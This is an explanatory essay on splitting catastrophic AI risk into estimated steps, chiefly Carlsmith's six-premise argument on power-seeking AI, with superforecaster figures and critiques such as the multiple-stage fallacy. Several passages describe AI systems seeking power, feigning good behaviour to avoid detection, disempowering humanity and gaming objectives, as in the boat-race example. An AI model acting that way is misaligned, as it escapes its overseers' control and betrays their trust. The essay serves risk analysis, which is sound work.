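# What breaking catastrophic AI risk into steps is good for: setting priorities, forecasting and informing the public

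## What is a decomposition of catastrophic AI risk, and what is it used for?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A decomposition breaks one catastrophic outcome into the causal steps or routes that could lead to it, with a separate probability estimate for each. People use decompositions to decide how to prioritize work on reducing the risk, to make forecasts that people can check before any disaster, and to explain the risk to others.

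The alternative is to ask directly how likely an AI catastrophe is. Many people do, and their answer is informally called p(doom). Suppose one person says 2% and another says 30%. One may mean extinction and the other a very expensive accident. They may be thinking of different dates. One may count terrorists who use AI as a tool, while the other counts only AI systems that escape human control. Or they may mean the same thing but expect different futures, because one of them thinks that powerful AI is a century away, or that engineers will find it easy to control. The two numbers are compatible with all of these explanations, so the two people can argue at length without finding out why their answers differ.

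### Chains, branches and ways to draw them

*Top event* is safety engineers' term for the outcome whose probability they want to estimate. In AI risk, a top event needs a threshold of harm and a date, as in "AI systems cause more than a billion deaths before 2050". Without both, nobody can tell whether two estimates are for the same event. A *component* is one step, condition or route on the way to the top event.

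Many components have a *conditional probability*, which is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the chance that fire destroys a particular warehouse this year is tiny, but if a fire has started and the sprinklers have failed, the chance may be well over half.

In a *chain*, every step has to happen for the top event to occur, and the total is the product of the conditional probabilities:

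P(top event) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the made-up probabilities 50%, 40% and 10% gives a total of 2%. Adding a step can lower the total or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

With *branches*, any one of several routes is enough to cause a catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, starts from two routes on the agenda of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. One is misuse, where AI helps a bad actor carry out, say, a biological or cyber attack. The other is loss of control over systems that people had meant to align with their own intentions. A footnote adds a third possibility, harm from the interaction of many AI systems. Adding up the probabilities of the routes double-counts the cases where two of them happen together. If two routes are independent and have probabilities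 p and q, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For 3% and 5%, that gives 7.85%, a little less than the 8% from addition. An extra branch can only raise the total or leave it unchanged.

Most serious decompositions need both structures, and engineers have standard diagrams for combining them. An event tree starts from an initiating event and runs forward in time, branching wherever a safeguard may work or fail. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. A fault tree runs backwards from the top event to its causes, with an AND gate where several causes must all be present and an OR gate where any one is enough.

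A Bayesian network consists of variables and arrows between them, with no loops. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Unlike a tree, a network lets one cause act on several components. Very fast AI progress, for example, would leave people less time both to notice early failures and to repair them, and a network can represent the speed of progress as one variable with arrows to noticing and repair. When someone learns the value of one variable, they can use the rules of probability to update the probabilities of the others. But a network requires more judgements than a chain, because a yes-or-no variable with four yes-or-no causes needs sixteen conditional probabilities, while a step in a chain needs one.

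### Carlsmith's six premises

Much later work draws on a simple chain that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote while at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* profile page. The chain was part of the funder's "Worldview Investigations" project, but when Carlsmith posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its contents as his own rough and unstable views.

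Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes as his top event an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans and get it. "Existential catastrophe" is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The worry is that money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective, so a capable system with a badly chosen objective would have a reason to acquire them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat this "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. Carlsmith's top event is narrower than AI risk as a whole because it leaves out people who use AI to do harm on purpose.

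The short names in the table come from David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, who restates it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The percentages are Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, and each one assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | In plain words | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070 people can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
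| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
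| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column gives more information than the total at the bottom. On these figures, the chance that by 2070 the systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them is roughly even. The chance that such systems do a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power is about one in seven. Humanity contains the problem in more than half of those cases, which leaves about a 5% chance that it fails to.

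Some of the figures rest on much more argument than others. For Possibility, Carlsmith relied on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other investigations at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave a 20% chance that Incentives is false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work without any of them planning or understanding much.

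Carlsmith found the Alignment Difficulty premise harder to assess. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever input it received. But the premise covers only the inputs a system would actually receive after deployment, and he is much less sure that preventing power-seeking on those would be as hard. Developers might train the tendency away, limit what the system can do, or catch the problem in testing. A system might also pretend to be better behaved than it is, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour, because the system would have to care about being deployed and avoid detection.

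If dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, he thinks somebody will probably deploy them, because developers differ in caution and the careless ones put pressure on the rest. His doubts about Power-Seeking come largely from "warning shots", early failures in weaker systems that would alert people in time. The damage threshold of a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far below the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, which one estimate he cites puts at $16 trillion. Damage at that threshold falls far short of disempowering everyone, which is why he gives the next premise 40%. He admits he has not thought very much about Catastrophe.

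He considered the 5% uncertain. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which estimates changed. Raising Disempowerment alone from 40% to 80% would double the product, but so would moderate increases across the first five premises, to about 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. The first change would reflect much less confidence that humanity could recover from a serious failure, while the second would reflect slightly more pessimism about all five. The difference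 matters because the two changes would call for different work.

A version of the report less than half as long came out in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited for Oxford University Press. Thorstad takes his statement of the argument directly from this version. It has the same six claims and the same date of 2070, but the wording is shorter, and the Power-Seeking premise now has "high-impact ways" with no dollar threshold. Thorstad also drops the conditions that tie each premise to the ones before it. That doesn't affect his test of the argument, but anyone who wants to multiply the premises' probabilities has to put the conditions back. Carlsmith posted the shorter version online in 2023. Its conclusion uses phrases such as "more likely than not" and "quite plausible" for the steps and gives a number only for the total, which is still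 "greater than 10%".

Hadshar divides much the same argument into four parts rather than six (preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences), then splits most of them again. Under misalignment, she describes two ways a system could end up with a bad objective. In specification gaming, a system follows its instructions literally but doesn't do what was intended. For example, an AI agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score more by circling and crashing than by finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it afterwards. Either could produce the misaligned goal, so this step of Hadshar's argument has two branches. Her finer division also shows a difference in the evidence that Carlsmith's single premise about alignment would have hidden. In 2023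 she judged the evidence strong for specification gaming and more speculative for goal misgeneralisation.

### Why Carlsmith attached numbers

Carlsmith offers his probabilities as a way to communicate his current best guesses and of "facilitating productive disagreement". He thinks them better than phrases like "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 40%. The same preference appears in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a list for the people whom the organisation asked to review the report: even rough probabilities, it explains, are preferable to words like "plausible" and "unlikely". (By that standard the conclusion of the shorter version is a step backwards.)

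Rohin Shah's response in the Alignment Newsletter is a small example of the kind of disagreement Carlsmith hoped for. Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided that his probability for Power-Seeking was too low and moved to about 4%. He attributed most of the remaining gap from Carlsmith's 5% to his own greater optimism about possible remedies. He also thought, fairly, that the gap was tiny compared with the uncertainty they shared. But if they had exchanged only totals, 4% and 5% would have looked like agreement and hidden their difference over remedies. Superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy mostly on short-range questions, later gave figures for the same premises.

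Two readers can agree on the total risk but disagree widely about the steps that lead to it. One might think the relevant systems are very unlikely by 2070 but dangerous if they arrive, and give the six premises 10%, 80%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95%. Another might be nearly certain that the systems will be feasible but trust developers to prevent serious failures, and give 90%, 80%, 50%, 15%, 45% and 95%. Both totals are about 2%. If both readers then learn that the systems are feasible and raise their figure for Possibility to 100%, the first reader's total jumps to 22%, while the second's stays below 3%.

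Carlsmith built his chain of steps to set out an argument and show how far he believed it. He states that he is not addressing which interventions are available to lower the risk, or how they compare with work on other problems. His chain may still help somebody who wants to make those comparisons, but his lowest and highest percentages are not recommendations about where money should go.

### What each purpose asks of a component

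A decomposition used for setting priorities needs components that people can change. A funder choosing between a research programme and a new regulation needs to know which probabilities each would change, and by how much. Risk models of AI misuse that borrow from industrial safety often provide such components by tracing an attack step by step, so that a safeguard can be matched to a particular step. A component that nobody can influence may still greatly affect the total risk, but no project to change it would be worth funding.

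Forecasting needs components whose outcomes will be known by a set date, and *resolution criteria*, which are written rules for judging whether a forecast event has happened. Carlsmith says his premises are not precise enough to "forecast" in the sense that prediction markets require. In those markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, so everyone has to agree afterwards whether it did. He would welcome sharper versions, but warns that too much precision can shrink the set of scenarios a premise covers. With the trillion-dollar threshold, for example, economists could estimate the damage, but they would still have to decide whether it came from an AI system's faulty objectives or from something more ordinary, such as an operator's mistake. A question that resolves "yes" only after a trillion dollars of damage would also resolve too late to give much warning.

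To communicate the risk, a component has to mean the same thing to a lay reader as to the person who wrote it. Readers can easily miss the conditions attached to a probability. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but someone who saw it alone could easily think he gave AI a 40% chance of permanently disempowering humanity by 2070. His unconditional figure for that step was 5.4%. Vague wording is a less obvious problem. Carlsmith concedes that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. A person working out their own view can keep to one interpretation, so a premise can be clear enough for private reasoning but too vague to inform the public.

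Alignment Difficulty is a good component for setting priorities because funders can support work that would lower it, such as better methods for shaping what AI systems aim at and tests that expose dangerous tendencies before deployment. It is nearly useless as a forecasting question because no particular event would settle it. The premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and the answer depends on what counts as "much harder" and "superficially attractive". A forecaster would have to ask something narrower, perhaps whether a specified test catches a specified kind of misbehaviour by a certain year, and the answer would cover only part of what the premise claims.

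Catastrophe would be hard to judge even if it were worded precisely. Suppose that the other five premises have come true, and that historians in 2071 know every fact about who holds power and how they got it. They could still disagree about whether the outcome was an existential catastrophe, because that depends partly on what the AI systems would do with the future, which is a factual question, and partly on ethics. Thorstad lists several reasons a philosopher might reject the premise, including that improving the lives of individuals who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, that our descendants might have suffered, and that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith considers a related hope, that sufficiently intelligent systems would all converge on the right objectives, and finds it a bad reason for confidence. He also accepts that sharing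 power with AI systems might turn out to be the right path, but objects to humanity being forced onto it.

No forecasting tournament could score the 95%, and a safety programme has little to gain from trying to lower it. Keeping the premise separate is still useful for communication, because readers can see the value judgement and change it. A reader who accepts the other estimates but is undecided about the ethics can replace 95% with 50%, which gives a total of about 2.7%. The separate premise also makes clear what the total covers. Someone who hears of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe will probably picture extinction, but Carlsmith's figure includes futures in which people live on with no say in what happens to them.

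## Does splitting the question into steps distort the total?

If the conditional probabilities in a chain are correct, multiplying them gives the right total, however many steps the chain has. Any distortion must come from wrong probabilities or from routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. Several critics of Carlsmith's estimate think that chains encourage both kinds of mistake, and that these usually make the total too low.

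### The multiple-stage fallacy

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through, from an early "free-for-all" to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at about 75%.

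In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, but he objects to the 25%. Anyone who has watched Trump win four stages has learned a lot about Trump and Republican voters, and should expect him to do well in the fifth. Silver had probably estimated each stage from what he believed in 2015. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on the earlier steps don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

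A commenter under Yudkowsky's post applies this to cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Jeff Kaufman had split the chance of success into about thirty probabilities, which together implied only a 3% chance of freezing someone properly and keeping them that way. The commenter argues that if this did happen, a good explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful. Somebody would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival too, so the later probabilities should rise. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes the fallacy as "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's breakdown an egregious case of it, but several of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had not shown that.

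People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. The market's 75% for Trump's last two stages was roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates times an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Many people would have thought those figures overconfident, especially if they had read that events people call 90% likely tend to happen less than 90% of the time. But someone who never goes above 80% for any step will give a chain of ten steps at most an 11% chance, even if every step is practically certain, so an author who wants a low total can get one by adding steps.

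Some of the steps may not be necessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the convention. *Multiple stage fallacy*, Arbital's later write-up of the argument, points out that there was no such fight because Trump had already won enough delegates.

Yudkowsky advises never reasoning in this way, which goes much further than his evidence. He chose a forecast that had failed, and one failure can't show how often such forecasts fail, or whether Silver would have done better without the stages. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that produced the first superforecasters, recalled that the top forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time.

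Splitting the question can also make the total too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, discusses arguments that list many routes to the same outcome. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance because a lower number feels too confident. The chance of at least one is then 65%. If the right figure for each route was 2%, the total should have been 18%. The same reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes the total too low when the argument is a chain of steps that must all happen, so an author's choice of structure can decide the direction of the error.

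The wording of the top event may also affect the total. Carlsmith's chain describes a way for things to go wrong, which can lead readers to picture particular AI systems and ask whether those systems will take over. But one reckless developer could be enough to cause a takeover, and new developers keep arriving. Lasting safety requires reaching a state in which nobody will later deploy a system that takes over. A reader who put the risk at 5% may find that they are far less than 95% confident of reaching that state.

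However, the question about a safe state can easily be a wider one. It has no 2070 deadline, and if a safe state means a good future in general, the estimate also has to allow for people who misuse obedient AI systems, disasters unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely disappointing. To test whether the wording itself changes people's answers, a researcher would have to keep the outcome the same and vary only its description.

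### Carlsmith's replies and his shorter versions

Carlsmith partly agrees with these objections in his report. He accepts that people may fail to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and that extra premises will lower the total if people are reluctant to give any of them a very high probability. He also accepts that the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. He therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Still, he says he would be a lot less worried about the next half-century if he learned that a premise was false, which suggests he doesn't think most of the risk comes from scenarios his premises leave out.

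His main defence is that a direct estimate has biases of its own. A single number, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. Psychologists have documented a related mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than one part of it. People may also fail to multiply probabilities when they should. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this alleged failure to multiply. In ordinary life, success at one stage often makes success at the next more likely, so people may carry that expectation over to cases where it doesn't hold.

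In an appendix, Carlsmith also reduces his six premises to three. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build the relevant systems (65%). The second is that systems that don't seek power will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy (35%). The third is that dangerous systems will then disempower humanity to an extent that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from the six-premise version.

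A second version words the same three steps positively, with a 35% chance that the systems won't be feasible, a 65% chance that the alignment problem won't be so hard if they are feasible, and an 80% chance that they won't disempower humanity if the problem is that hard. Any one of these is enough to avoid the catastrophe, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20), or about 95%. He also rewords all six premises positively, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and again gets about 95%.

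The agreement between these versions is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter. Carlsmith had spent a long time thinking in terms of six premises, and he deliberately made his figures consistent. The six positive probabilities are the original ones subtracted from 100%. He says the exercise probably does little to remove the bias, though he found it somewhat helpful as a check. A better test would give each version to a different group of people who had seen none of the others.

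The three-premise version also allows a direct comparison with one of Carlsmith's strongest critics, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy, and partly because some catastrophes, such as those from accidental deployment, don't fit all three premises. The two totals are more than 70 percentage points apart even though both use the same short chain, so most of the disagreement must be about AI rather than about how the question is split. The two men differ most on the last two premises, which Soares put at 95% each and Carlsmith put at 35% and 20%.

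### What superforecasters made of the six premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment later recruited superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of his premises. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and Carlsmith understands that other superforecasters joined in there. A final round of updating followed in May 2023. The table gives the group's median (middle) estimates from that round. As before, each estimate assumes that the premises above it are true.

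| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 58% | 41.8% |
| Power-Seeking | 25% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The group's medians for the steps through Alignment Difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure. Its medians for the remaining three steps multiply to 0.5%, against about 25% for his. The biggest difference is over Disempowerment, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of power. If the group had given that step Carlsmith's 40% and changed nothing else, its product for all the steps would have been 1.7%.

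These forecasters were willing to give 90% to one step and 5% to another. Yudkowsky warned about a different pattern, in which a long string of cautious, middling probabilities produces a low total. Most of the forecasters' optimism concerns what happens after the first serious failure.

Good Judgment also asked for the probability that all six premises were true, and the group's median was 1%. That is five times the product in the table, although both figures are for the same event and date.

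Some or all of the gap could have arisen even if every forecaster was consistent, because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate a chain of two steps. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

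Real inconsistency could produce the same gap. A forecaster might give six reasonable-looking answers, feel that 0.2% is far too confident for something so uncertain, and put down 1%. To reach 1% with the other five medians unchanged, the group would have had to give Disempowerment about 24%, which is a very different view of humanity's chances from 5%. Comparing each forecaster's total with the product of that forecaster's own answers would separate inconsistency from the effect of multiplying medians. Good Judgment asked the forecasters, in an extra question about the multiple-stage fallacy, whether multiplying gave them a significantly different number from a direct estimate.

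Whichever explanation is right, the direct estimate is only a fifth of Carlsmith's original 5%. Splitting the question into steps may have lowered the group's total, but it can't account for most of the gap between that total and Carlsmith's.

The 1% is consistent with another estimate from the same project. The group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work, by 2070. Unlike the 1%, the 6% assumes that AGI arrives, and it covers an extra 130 years. The group also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and multiplying that by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows by 2200. That fits with a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if a little more than half the risk comes afterwards.

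The 40% for AGI is technically compatible with the 80% for Possibility, because the systems that Possibility describes need not meet the definition of AGI. Carlsmith agrees, but he is less sure that the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

The results made Carlsmith only slightly more sceptical of his own estimate. He had not found the reviewers' written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that reach decades ahead, where their record is less proven. He had also already accounted for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was particularly unwilling to defer to the 40% for Catastrophe, because he considers that premise largely a matter of ethics. Someone who takes the group's forecasts seriously but agrees with him on the ethics can replace the group's 40% with his 95%, which raises the product from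 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Experiments on estimating by parts

Since the 1970s, researchers have been comparing direct estimates with estimates built from parts, mostly on questions with known answers. The parts are often quantities. For example, few people can guess how much milk people in Chicago drink in a year, but many can guess the city's population and how much one person drinks in a day. If one guess is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

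In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two roughly equal groups. One group answered a problem directly and the other answered a version broken into parts. People made better judgements when the problem was broken into parts, especially when they knew little about it.

Later work found that the benefit of splitting depends on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was both extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain values, but it often made estimates worse on the other problems.

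Splitting a question into steps can make the answer worse if people are wrong about the parts. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to devise their own breakdowns and use them to check an answer to an estimation problem. Participants could learn to build complete and useful breakdowns, but wrong facts in one of the steps could seriously bias the result. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, a study of when conclusions assembled from fragments beat unaided ones, cautions that a breakdown may produce a worse answer than a direct guess if it makes a simple question conceptually harder.

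Those experiments were mostly about quantities. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher studied probabilities, which is closer to Carlsmith's task. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, giving either a direct probability or conditional probabilities that the researchers combined mathematically. The students answered the questionnaire more than once so that the researchers could see how stable the answers were. The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The combined probabilities were more stable and more accurate than the direct ones.

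The researchers' explanation is that combining conditional probabilities evens out random errors and makes the result less extreme. That helps with general-knowledge questions, on which people are often overconfident, but the benefit doesn't carry over easily to a chain of steps. Conditioning usually means estimating the probability of an answer under each of several conditions and taking a weighted average, which has to lie between the highest and lowest estimates. The total of a chain is a product, which can be far lower than any of the probabilities multiplied, and small errors towards the middle that do little damage to an average can build up in it.

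Not every study found a benefit. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Henrion, Fischer and Mullin asked people for whole probability distributions over unknown quantities. Splitting the quantities into parts did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration, which is how closely people's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

The best evidence about missing routes comes from a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, *Fault Trees*. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems", to which people assigned an average of 7.8% of failures.

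Other participants saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those failures belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. In another version, which left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, it should have risen to 61.1% but reached only 22.7%. Experienced mechanics also made too little allowance for the missing branches. People gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches.

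This is a reason to doubt small allowances for "everything else", including Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two. His allowance may be right, but it is too small if he is as insensitive to omissions as the mechanics were. The finding about split branches suggests that anyone who starts from a long list of possible disasters could instead overestimate the risk, since dividing one route into several may make it seem more likely.

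Splitting helped most on problems where people knew very little about the total, and an AI catastrophe is such a problem. But people also know very little about some of its parts. Somebody estimating Chicago's milk consumption has bought milk and knows roughly how big cities are, whereas nobody has watched humanity try to contain an AI system that has done a trillion dollars of damage. The experiments are a reason to try a decomposition and compare it with a direct estimate, but not to trust the product of the steps more whenever the two disagree.

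### When the same facts affect several steps

Someone may also be unsure what probability to give a step, and how the uncertainties about different steps combine can matter more than the number of steps. Suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on facts that nobody yet knows. The two values are equally likely. If the facts behind one step are unrelated to the facts behind the other, there are four equally likely cases, with products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.25 and their median is 0.09.

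Now suppose that the same fact decides both components, so they are either both low or both high. The product is 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41. Nobody's opinion about either component has changed, but the overall probability has risen by nearly two-thirds. In general, the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two quantities move together:

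mean(p × q) = mean(p) × mean(q) + cov(p, q)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.41.

This is also the failure to update that Yudkowsky complains about. The first step has a 50% chance at first. If it happens, the components are probably both high, and the chance of the second step rises to 82% (since 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41). A person who gives 50% to both steps has left out the update. With six such components, the chance that every step happens is 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they move together. In the second case, the correct conditional probabilities climb from 50% to 82%, then 89%, and then about 90%, and people hesitate to give figures like these.

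In AI risk, several steps might depend on how hard it is in general to control systems that are cleverer than people. If it is very hard, developers are more likely to build dangerous systems, more likely to miss the early signs, and less likely to contain a failure. Conditional probabilities can account for this, but only if the forecaster revises the later ones to assume that the earlier steps happened.

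*'Dissolving' AI Risk* is the most ambitious attempt to apply the arithmetic of uncertainty to Carlsmith's chain. Bates, a health economist, wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 15%. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered its survey, which had six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The steps had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI already existed, and one of them separated out cases where people deliberately order an AI system to do something catastrophic.

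Multiplying the group's averages for the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates also asked for the overall risk directly, and the average answer was 23.2%. For the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. So the product was lower than the direct answer in both groups, as Yudkowsky would predict, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. (As with the superforecasters, multiplying group averages may account for some of that.)

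Bates then used a spreadsheet to pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord asked why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

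The totals are so lopsided because a low answer in a chain can shrink the total sharply, and even a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%. If the next answer is 100%, the highest possible, the total stays at 1.3%.

Bates's 1.6% summary of this distribution is open to a serious objection because it is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low values a lot of influence. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, pointed out that the ordinary mean of the same simulated totals is 9.65%. When Bates left out outlying answers at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

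Anyone who has to act on the estimate should generally use the ordinary mean. One reader describes a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with both equally likely. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth taking, with an average gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, which would make the bet look bad. Bates replied that the distribution matters more than any average, since low-risk and high-risk worlds need different policies, and that there are reasonable arguments for either mean. That is a fair defence of looking at the whole distribution, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe.

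It's also doubtful that the distribution describes possible worlds at all. Suppose one respondent thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both will answer 50%. The spread between respondents shows how much they disagree, and it can be narrow even when each of them is deeply unsure what kind of world they live in, or wide when each is certain. By Bates's own account, almost everyone in the survey thought the risk was higher than 1.6%.

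Another problem is that picking each answer from a random respondent treats the answers as independent, so the simulation can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and gives the example of AGI that copies a human brain, which could affect both when AGI arrives and how easy it is to align. Bates's early attempts to fix this suggested that the problem was not fatal, but that solving it would take a better statistician than Bates.

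The survey answers show some sign of dependence. According to Bates, five respondents gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, for a total of 19 low answers among 42 people with six questions each. If low answers fell at random, we would expect fewer than one person to give three or more, but three people did. Bates thought this clustering too slight to alter the conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely than high-risk ones. That may be right about the survey, but the clustering only shows whether people who are optimistic about one step are optimistic about the others. The steps could be linked in reality even if the respondents' answers were not.

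Bates's use of the geometric mean of odds also hides some of the effect of dependence between components. In the example with two components, letting them move together raises the ordinary mean of the probabilities from 0.25 to 0.41. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, rises only from about 0.13 to 0.17, and the geometric mean of the probabilities stays at 0.09.

The more steps a risk is split into, the harder it is to measure how they all depend on one another. With n steps there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Carlsmith's six steps have fifteen pairwise correlations to estimate, and ten steps would have forty-five. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found the problem still unsolved. Simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent or nearly so. Bayesian networks can represent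 the links, but they are hard to compute at large scale, and it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers for them from experts.

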